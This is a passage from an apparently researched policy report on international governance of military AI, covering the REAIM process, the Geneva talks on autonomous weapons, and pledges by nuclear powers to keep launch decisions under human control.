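The last argument concerns practical help. Most countries will buy military AI from someone else, and many have few people who know how to test it. An officer from such a country learns more from watching another force run a legal review than from reading that reviews are desirable. The working groups under the Declaration offered this kind of help, and Just Security argued before the A Coruña summit that REAIM could take over some of it. *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* (Etyang, 2026) reports that Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, similarly wants the Nairobi summit to emphasize training and stronger institutions.

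Another argument is for patience, because some norms spread slowly until so many states have accepted them that the rest find it awkward to stand apart, and then spread quickly. Political scientists call this a norm cascade. Just Security argues that the American retreat has made a cascade harder to achieve for military AI, partly because so much of the world's AI technology comes from the United States. But REAIM began as a project of middle powers, and RSIS thinks the Netherlands and South Korea can keep it going.

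### Vague terms and absent powers

The Declaration's wording is easy to criticize. It uses "appropriate" or "appropriately" ten times in two pages. States should take appropriate legal steps, exercise appropriate care, carry out appropriate testing and install appropriate safeguards, and each government decides what counts as appropriate. This wording probably helped attract endorsers, but it also makes a breach very hard to prove.

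Minab is a good test of the Declaration's measure on training. Bloomberg reported that some Central Command staff wrongly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. If so, they misunderstood a limit of the software, which is what the measure should prevent. But the text only calls for staff to understand a system "sufficiently", so the US government could reply that the training was adequate and individuals made mistakes. Outsiders cannot check that claim, and other endorsing states have no committee to complain to and no right to an answer.

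Captains could see most violations of the Incidents at Sea Agreement for themselves, whereas the Declaration regulates conduct inside a ministry or a software company, where other states cannot observe it. The working groups, which have stopped, came closest to a regular review.

The Declaration's vague wording is a particular handicap between rivals, because "appropriate" testing is not the kind of simple, conspicuous limit Schelling described. Better testing may prevent some malfunctions, but the Declaration does nothing to reduce the suspicion that follows one, as it has no provision for warning another state of an exercise or explaining an accident. The United States, China and Russia are the states most likely to face each other in such a crisis, and only the United States has endorsed the Declaration.

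Those who want binding law conclude that states need obligations they cannot quietly set aside. But binding rules would not bring back the absent powers, since Russia and the United States object to them even more strongly than to voluntary ones. Sceptics of both approaches can cite the same record. China endorsed one REAIM document when doing so required nothing of it, then refused the next over a single sensitive subject. The United States led the effort until an election changed its policy.

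### Whether endorsement has changed national policy

Few governments are publicly known to have cited the Declaration or a REAIM document as their reason for adopting a rule they had previously lacked or resisted. Such cases would be convincing evidence of influence. Among the leading endorsers, the Pentagon, NATO and Britain already had their own policies by 2022, so the voluntary texts of 2023 mostly recorded what they had decided earlier.

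The American case is evidence against voluntary norms having a strong effect. The United States endorsed the Declaration and two REAIM documents, but it later cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm and, according to Just Security, adopted an AI strategy in 2026 that mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle.

Another indication is that only 31 states replied when the UN secretary-general asked for views on military AI, compared with 73 when he asked about autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues take this to mean that governments have thought less about military AI as a whole. Even if all 31 had endorsed the Declaration, nearly half of its endorsers did not reply. This is a small failing, but they had undertaken to promote the Declaration's measures publicly, and a reply would have been an easy way to do so.

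Some of the norms' influence may not be public. An official in a defence ministry might, for example, win an argument over the testing budget by citing a promise the minister made in Seoul. The clearest effect so far is diplomatic. REAIM's sponsors took its ideas to the General Assembly, where 167 states voted to discuss them, almost three times as many as had endorsed the Declaration.

The endorsers could supply better evidence themselves, since the Declaration commits them to release information on what they have done. RSIS argued in February that a further summit should focus on putting limits into practice instead of producing a fourth document. If governments brought their own policies and test procedures to Nairobi, others could at least compare them and see which endorsers had none.

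## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The treaty talks that diplomats were waiting on in 2026 take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty whose members meet in Geneva. The talks deal only with autonomous weapons, a much narrower subject than REAIM's, but could produce binding law. After 13 years they have produced none, and in November 2026 the members gave themselves two more years to write a text.

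### How the convention works

The CCW has 128 parties. It consists of a convention with general provisions and five protocols on particular weapons. Campaigners for early action often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before armies had used it. A protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 had joined the laser protocol, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference papers.

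The parties decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. A government that dislikes a proposed protocol can also let it pass and decline to join.

The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, met informally from 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that some governments then wanted a treaty, others wanted a voluntary text, and others thought no further legal measures were necessary. In December 2021 the United States rejected a binding agreement and suggested a code of conduct, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021).

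A compromise in 2023 postponed the dispute. The parties asked the experts to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group then met formally for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

### What the experts agreed

Most of the drafting followed a two-part approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. France, Germany and five other European states proposed a version of it in 2022. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and seven other states submitted draft articles that also combined prohibitions with other measures, all based on existing law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Several opponents of a treaty therefore accept the structure, but they disagree with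 the treaty's supporters about which weapons to ban and whether the bans or restrictions should go beyond international humanitarian law, the existing law of war.

The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The definition excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing. Maven, as officials describe its use in Iran, would fall outside the definition because an officer chose each target.

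Aurel Sari, a legal scholar, argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the wording is looser than it appears. An earlier draft from December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The chairman said the new phrase meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and these roles can change during a battle. Equipment that is not itself a weapon might then count as part of one and might need a legal review under Article 36. On this reading, software like Maven could become part of an autonomous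 weapon if commanders connected it to launchers and no longer required the officer's approval.

In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the elements require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and that they specify how people exercise both (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). 日本時事新聞 lists the main measures. States should operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, suitably limit the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area, and be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias, and they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. The Pentagon's directive already has comparable rules on time, area and switching a weapon off, which probably made these measures easier for the United States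 to accept.

### Disputes over the text

The day before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch explained his latest draft, paragraph by paragraph. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he had deleted one paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Austria said the paragraph dealt with manufacturing and other issues.

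The paragraphs on the human role were so contentious that the chair moved them to an informal evening session. Another paragraph required that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Some delegations objected that its terms had no agreed meaning in the law of war. The American delegate wanted the text to separate legal duties clearly from good practice, partly because governments are party to different treaties. Armenia asked for a provision on transferring these weapons to other countries, but that draft did not include one.

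France and Canada were ready to accept the draft as it stood, and Switzerland called it the minimum basis for going further. The draft was changed nonetheless, and Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had demanded last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the final report understated the group's progress but was enough to start negotiations.

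### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also considered the September draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, but wanted to add firm prohibitions. It proposes to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature wherever it is, but a house becomes a lawful target only in certain circumstances, such as when soldiers fire from it, and may stop being one when they leave. Under the proposal, a person would have to judge whether the house is a lawful target.

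The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people responds to a similar problem. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, but a sensor may detect only a person in uniform. Critics can reply that software might learn to recognise raised hands, and that frightened soldiers miss such signals too. The ban would be simpler to apply than a performance standard because nobody would have to settle how well a particular machine recognises these signals.

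The experts adopted a report that contains neither ban, although the ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC told the parties that the group had restated general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on what to prohibit or limit.

### The case that existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. The United States likewise says nobody has shown a need for new legal limits.

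The legal argument against a new ban is stronger than campaigners sometimes admit. If a drone cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, using it in a village is already illegal because the law forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a ban would add little. If the drone can tell them apart better than a pilot could, a ban would take away a lawful weapon and might leave commanders with a bomb that kills more civilians. A 2018 US white paper, summarised by the Congressional Research Service (2024), argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

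According to Breaking Defense (2023), the United States also fears that a treaty would constrain only the countries that obey it and would not address the dangers of faulty algorithms outside weapons. It prefers a voluntary text, which governments could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as the technology changes.

Supporters of a treaty argue that the law of war was written for people making decisions and gives weapons designers too little guidance. It forbids indiscriminate attacks but does not say how long a drone may search for targets without supervision, or over how large an area. Austria warned that without more specific rules, every government would develop its own interpretation. Governments already differ enough that the same armed drone could count as under human control in one country but not in another.

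The argument that existing law is enough works best against a broad ban whose effect depends on how well a machine performs. It is less persuasive against specific limits on time, area or type of target, since these would settle questions that the general rules leave open. The claim about accuracy may prove true of some weapons, but it needs evidence from combat, which a white paper on automation's potential does not provide.

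### The Review Conference of November 2026

At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, the parties had to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year and argued that the remaining disagreements should be settled in those negotiations. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text. A third proposal, for a protocol by 2028, attracted wider support than the seven countries' faster timetable.

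| Plan | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal form | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

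Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. The most detailed account of the closed negotiations is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account rests on what delegates told him in the corridors.

By Thursday evening, delegations had put the main parts of the 2028 proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night, treaty supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Under the text at about two in the morning, the experts were still to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions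 and restrictions. Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", although the convention's full title contains nearly the same phrase. Its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

Other military powers were less obstructive in public and left room for binding rules, but did not all call for a treaty. China told the September preparatory meeting that it supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject and gave priority to preserving the consensus on the experts' report. France had described that report as a set of elements for a possible future instrument, which the parties could refine later. In 2022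 France and Germany had proposed outlawing weapons that operate wholly outside human control and regulating others.

### What the new mandate allows

Under the adopted mandate, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that explains how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how to implement it. They must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and report to the parties in 2028.

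This is progress compared with the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements. The conference also endorsed the elements agreed in September, so the experts can start from those. The mandate allows them to write prohibitions, but a single objection can keep a prohibition out of the text or prevent the group from recommending a protocol.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a statement (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have to draft an instrument, but the governments that disagreed about binding law still have to agree to adopt it.

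### How many states want binding rules

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the most frequently cited count from the conference. The group is a coalition of campaigners, and JURIST notes that its total includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

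The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, so its counts of supporting states are larger than those in the Geneva talks. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW parties to begin negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus opposed it, and China abstained. The United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed 152 to 4 in December 2023.

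These numbers measure different things. The October resolution called for negotiations without deciding whether the outcome should be binding, so the 163 states that voted for it did not promise to sign a treaty. Even by the lower counts, support for binding rules extends well beyond the seven countries that led the effort, but it does not include several of the states most likely to use advanced autonomous weapons against each other.

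### Which rules would limit escalation

Much of the Geneva debate concerns civilians. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) noted that autonomous weapons might make escalation more likely, but described the CCW as examining whether they can comply with humanitarian law. Even weapons that comply with that law can start a larger war.

Suppose two navies are fighting a limited conflict and one releases an autonomous missile to search for enemy warships. The missile finds a destroyer belonging to the enemy's main ally, which has just joined the fighting but has so far only escorted convoys. The destroyer is military by nature, and no civilians are nearby. Attacking it could satisfy the ICRC's rule on targets and still cross a threshold that brings the ally's whole fleet into the war.

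Limits on area and duration would help more in this case. The navy could confine the missile to waters where the navy expected to find only its original enemy, and make the missile stop searching after an hour. A time limit also reduces the risk that a weapon attacks after a ceasefire. The ability to stop a weapon gives leaders another chance to act on a warning, as long as the radio link works. A ban on unpredictable weapons would address accidental escalation most directly, because a government cannot contain a conflict if it does not know what its weapons will attack.

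The ban on targeting people would mainly protect civilians, wounded soldiers and those who surrender. It might also prevent some deaths that would provoke retaliation, but it would still allow attacks on radars, aircraft and warships, which matter more in a confrontation between major powers. Measures against biased data also mainly protect civilians. Rules on responsibility and the chain of command serve both to protect civilians and to limit escalation, since they deter recklessness and help a government establish whether anyone ordered an attack.

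The main elements do not provide for a hotline, notice of exercises or a procedure for explaining an accident to a rival, all of which would calm a crisis. Most humanitarian law also applies only during armed conflict, but many dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft happen in peacetime. Even with a protocol on the September model, states would therefore still need conduct rules like those in the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

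### A treaty without the main military powers

Løvold concludes that states serious about new law must now pursue it outside the CCW. They could ask the General Assembly to open negotiations, which it can do by majority vote, or they could write a treaty among willing governments, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. In 1996 a CCW conference tightened the rules on mines but could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban. They finished the treaty in 1997, and 122 states signed it that December, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

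The Mine Ban Treaty went further than consensus would have allowed, and most of its members destroyed their stocks. It also influenced some countries that never joined. The United States largely stopped using anti-personnel mines for many years, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The treaty had less influence on governments that felt directly threatened. Russia used mines widely in Ukraine, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

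Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise in this way. Mines are familiar, and investigators can identify one from its fragments, whereas a wrecked drone may not show whether a person or software chose its target. Mines were also old and cheap, and many generals thought they could manage without them. Armies are only now learning what autonomous weapons can do, and may be less willing to give them up.

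The security objection to a treaty is that, without the major powers, it would bind only the more cautious countries. 日本時事新聞 argues that if North Korea, Russia and China stayed out, Japan would accept limits on its weapons while its neighbours did not. In 2024 Tokyo said it wanted "effective rules" made by consensus, with the technologically advanced states taking part. For the same reason, Russia calls talks in any forum other than the CCW group counterproductive. In its 2024 submission on autonomous weapons, the United States also defended the group because delegations bring military, technical and legal experts.

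One weakness in the defence of consensus is that even a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so Moscow and Washington could have allowed negotiations and stayed out of the result. Their resistance to negotiations, and to a separate treaty, suggests that they expect a treaty to put pressure on states that do not join, or at least to create expectations inconvenient to both governments.

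Whether such a treaty would be better law depends on the rule it sets. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could save lives even if the largest powers refused it, because smaller armies also fight wars and member states could refuse to make or sell such weapons. A majority of states could write that ban in plain terms, while two more years of consensus talks are unlikely to produce it.

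The CCW remains the more promising forum for rules meant to prevent escalation between the United States, China and Russia, though the result may be weak. Such rules have much less value if none of the three accepts them, and all three accepted the September report, including its measures on area, duration and the ability to stop a weapon. The experts could make those measures more precise by 2028 without first settling whether machines may ever target people. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate a ban on such targeting elsewhere at the same time. This would risk giving Russia an excuse to leave the Geneva talks, but a credible alternative might also make its veto less useful.

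## Pledges to keep nuclear launch under human control

Between 2022 and 2024, the United States, Britain, France and China each said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They made these commitments in policy statements and at a summit, not in a treaty. The promise is much narrower than anything under discussion in Geneva, and how much it covers depends on which steps between the first sign of an attack and a launch order count as part of the decision.

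### From warning to launch order

Specialists call the equipment, staff and procedures behind these steps nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The process starts when satellites or radars pick up what may be missiles in flight. AI could combine their data and spot a launch sooner than a person watching several screens. Officers then assess whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading. Software could help them compare conflicting signals, or make the assessment itself and give them a probability.

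If the officers believe the warning, they brief the national leader, who decides whether to respond and how. An AI model could draw up the options or predict the enemy's reaction to each. The leader's order then travels down a chain of people to the crews who launch the missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, says no known system has a button that fires missiles directly. The people in the chain have to check that an order is genuine and prevent a launch without one. AI could help them check the order, or a government could in theory use it to replace them.

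Other uses, such as predicting which missile parts will fail or planning a cruise missile's route before a war, are less controversial. Outsiders do not know which of these uses each country has adopted. Lora Saalman of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, found that China and India have released little official information about their nuclear command systems, while the United States has published a great deal, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *E-newsletter of the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks* (2026).

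The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear launch process during the Cold War. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had no working link to the leadership, it automatically transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, who still had to act for a launch to occur.

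### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the key officer on duty, concluded that the computer had made an error and did not report an attack to his superiors. If he had reported one, Schwartz and Horowitz write, the Soviet leadership might have ordered immediate retaliation.

An American false alarm in November 1979 shows why it is hard to give software this kind of doubt. A training tape somehow ended up in an operational warning computer. A realistic training tape contains the sensor readings of a real attack, so an AI system that examined only those readings would almost certainly have reported one. Someone had to look beyond the sensor data to see that the warning was false.

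Petrov's decision shows that a person can stop a machine's error from spreading, but one case is not enough to estimate how often people will do so. Another officer on duty that night might have passed the alarm on, though Petrov's superiors might have doubted it too. Automation bias may also make officers less inclined to question software that is more reliable.

People made matters worse in another episode the same year. The Soviet Union had a computer program, VRYAN, that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Its operators biased the results by feeding it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness. This contributed to a scare in which Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise, Able Archer. The two episodes suggest that a human check is most useful when the person has information from outside the system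 and is free to disbelieve its output, and having a person in the process does not guarantee either condition.

### What the four governments promised

The American, British and French statements date from 2022. The United States pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for every action that is critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions about starting or ending nuclear use. Britain promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of any AI in its strategic systems. France endorsed a commitment to "maintain human control and involvement" in actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear weapons, and Britain has also affirmed this wording.

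The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and advice that reach a leader, and "executing" extends it to the crews who carry out the order. Britain's phrase about political control, taken alone, might require only that an elected leader make the final choice.

In October 2024 the Biden administration instructed its own agencies to keep the American promise. Arms Control Today's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* reports that a new framework prohibited them from using AI to remove the human from those same actions and allowed no waivers.

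The next month, on 16 November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records their agreement on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account calls for "human control, instead of AI" over that decision. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

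The Lima understanding is a single sentence in each government's summary of a meeting. It does not mention "informing" or "executing". This may explain why Beijing could accept it just two months after declining to endorse the Seoul summit's document, mainly because of a passage on the same subject.

Congress also put a related principle into the defence act for fiscal year 2025. *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, as recorded in AGORA, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. It also supports using AI to strengthen the security of early-warning networks. It sets no penalty and does not specify the human actions required.

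### Whether the promises still stand

Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security weakened the American position. It rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) notes that the Biden administration had published its framework of prohibited uses along with that memorandum. The framework's ban on removing a human from nuclear decisions therefore appears to have lapsed. The published text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though it calls for a classified annex that might.

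The provision in the defence act remains in force because a president cannot repeal a law by memorandum. A Senate bill would add an explicit ban on the Pentagon using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. That wording covers the final act, but it covers the information behind the decision less fully than the 2022 statement does.

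It is unclear whether the two governments still affirm the Lima sentence. Xi, who agreed to it, remains in power. After Xi met Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would logically include nuclear decisions, but requiring humans to be "involved" is weaker than requiring them to be in control. If the Lima sentence matters to both governments, they could easily remove the doubt by repeating it.

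### Votes at the United Nations

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to make the promise universal. Its resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded continued human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems will never "autonomously initiate" a decision to use nuclear weapons. It also invited them to tell other countries voluntarily how they carry out those policies.

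The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. United Nations records show that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine opponents. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained. The resolution cites the Lima sentence and the French and British commitment, but none of the four governments that made those statements voted for it.

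Their votes do not necessarily mean they have abandoned their promises. The resolution goes further than the Lima sentence because it covers the whole of NC3, and it treats human control as a temporary measure until all nuclear weapons are gone. Governments that expect to keep their arsenals could object to either point. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step towards lower risk, limited by rivalry and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

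Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, met in New York in April and May 2026 to review it. According to South Asia Monitor's *Slow Drift Towards Catastrophe*, their first draft referred to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, but the final draft said only that discussions about the risks of emerging technologies should continue. InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the earlier wording on AI in nuclear command. If so, the United States and China did not object to it, which is modest evidence that both could still accept such a statement.

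The members did not adopt even the weaker text. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the failure largely to a dispute over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. AI therefore did not cause the collapse. The treaty's members will not have another chance to settle the wording at a full conference until the next review in 2031.

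Countries without nuclear weapons have continued to call for human control. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons urged the states that have them to ensure it, and warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

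### Russia's position

Russia is the largest nuclear power that has made no comparable public pledge. It voted against resolution 80/23 and was reportedly the only state to oppose the language on AI in the 2026 treaty review. At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, it has accepted the need for human control in general but wants each state to decide what form it takes.

Russia's refusal to make the pledge may partly reflect a wider distrust of disclosure. *Messages from Moscow* quotes a Russian report to the 2026 review, which warned that an "ill-considered policy" on transparency could increase strategic risks. Moscow might also want to leave adversaries uncertain about how Perimeter works today, though that is a guess. The refusal does not show that Russia plans to automate launches. Even Dead Hand, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, left the final step to a person, so Russia could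 arguably keep such a system and still satisfy the Lima wording.

### A clear line with wide gaps

Of the limits that governments have discussed for military AI, human control of nuclear launch comes closest to the simple, conspicuous kind that Schelling thought rivals could keep. It requires only that a person make any decision to use a nuclear weapon, so diplomats do not have to agree on degrees of autonomy first. Rivals also share an interest in the rule, because a government whose software started a nuclear war by mistake would probably suffer as much as its enemy.

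These pledges must depend mainly on that shared interest, because the verification problem Kahl described applies here too. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* concludes that any agreement limiting AI in nuclear command would be fundamentally unverifiable.

The same article describes how a state could keep the promise and still leave people with little control. Software could process all the sensor data, judge that an attack was under way and give the president a confident recommendation before any person was involved. The president would still decide, as the Lima sentence requires, but would have no independent information for judging the recommendation. The American and French statements of 2022 should prevent this because they cover "informing" the decision. But they do not specify what a person must do at the warning stage, so an officer who forwards the software's conclusion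 unchanged might satisfy them.

A country's nuclear forces also affect how dangerous this would be. Some missiles, such as those in fixed silos, are vulnerable to a first strike, so a government may plan to launch them on warning, before the attacker's weapons arrive. This leaves little time to discover that an alarm is false. A government that relied on less vulnerable forces could wait longer, whatever software it used, but the pledges do not cover which forces a government relies on.

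The pledges also do not address attacks on another country's NC3. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games that Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many of the players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's NC3 did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. The results suggest that some players saw an advantage in striking first when they could interfere with the enemy's response, though percentages from a game do not predict what governments would do.

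AI could cause the same problem without being part of anyone's nuclear command. A military might let an AI system carry out non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve nuclear forces, the enemy might think its ability to retaliate is under attack. Both governments could still truthfully say that only their leaders can order a nuclear strike. The first draft at the 2026 treaty review mentioned this entanglement of conventional and strategic forces, but negotiators removed that passage too.

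### Whether the pledge costs anything

A sceptic could dismiss the promise as a ban on something nobody intended to do. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* says no one has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch, and calls giving launch codes to a chatbot a misleading caricature. If that is right, governments gave up nothing in Lima, and their promise is weak evidence of how they would behave under pressure.

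But the idea has had some advocates. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They feared that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles would leave too little time to respond before an attack destroyed the country's command system. An automated response, they argued, would assure an enemy that retaliation would follow anyway. Few scholars agree with them, but the Soviet Union built Dead Hand because of a similar fear.

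A promise can also be useful because it requires governments to give up little. They can agree to it before any of them has bought an automated system or trained forces to depend on one, and officials who oppose such a system later can cite the promise. But it is poor evidence that the same governments would accept limits on AI they do want, such as early-warning software.

### Whether AI could make nuclear command safer

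Many who want people to decide on launch also want more AI in the steps before it. Better software could reduce false alarms and the chance that operators miss a real attack. It could also search a country's own NC3 for weaknesses that an enemy might exploit. In work that Schwartz and Horowitz quote, Jessica Cox and Heather Williams support many such uses but insist that there should "always" be a human in the loop for targeting and using nuclear weapons. Their position fits the Lima sentence easily and could fit the American wording if officers still assessed the warning themselves.

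Critics of such software cite the lack of real attacks to train it on, and its speed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a country could not undo a mistaken nuclear strike. Klare reports that experts fear false or corrupted data could "poison" the systems that advise leaders and lead to a hasty launch.

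How a country uses AI in its warning process probably matters more than whether it uses it. If AI provides a separate assessment alongside existing radars and satellites, an officer can compare the two and has a reason to wait when they disagree. The officer loses that comparison if AI merges every source into one answer. Governments could therefore strengthen the pledges by promising to keep at least one source of warning that people can read without AI. Rivals could not verify this promise either, but each government would benefit from keeping it even if others did not.

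### Automated threats

The most troubling argument against relying on the pledge is that automation could help a government win a confrontation. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine might gain the same advantage, because the machine would carry out the threat regardless of the consequences.

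Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in Britain with three survey experiments. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. At first President Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces. He then explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. In some versions Putin kept the decision for himself, and in others an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the NATO attack. The text said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

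In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one of the two explicit threats. After the vague warning, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat of either kind, 56 percent did, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. The average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was about 12 percentage points higher with the automated threat than with the one Putin controlled. Of those who read the automated threat, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the other. They also thought an accidental launch more likely, by over 13 points.

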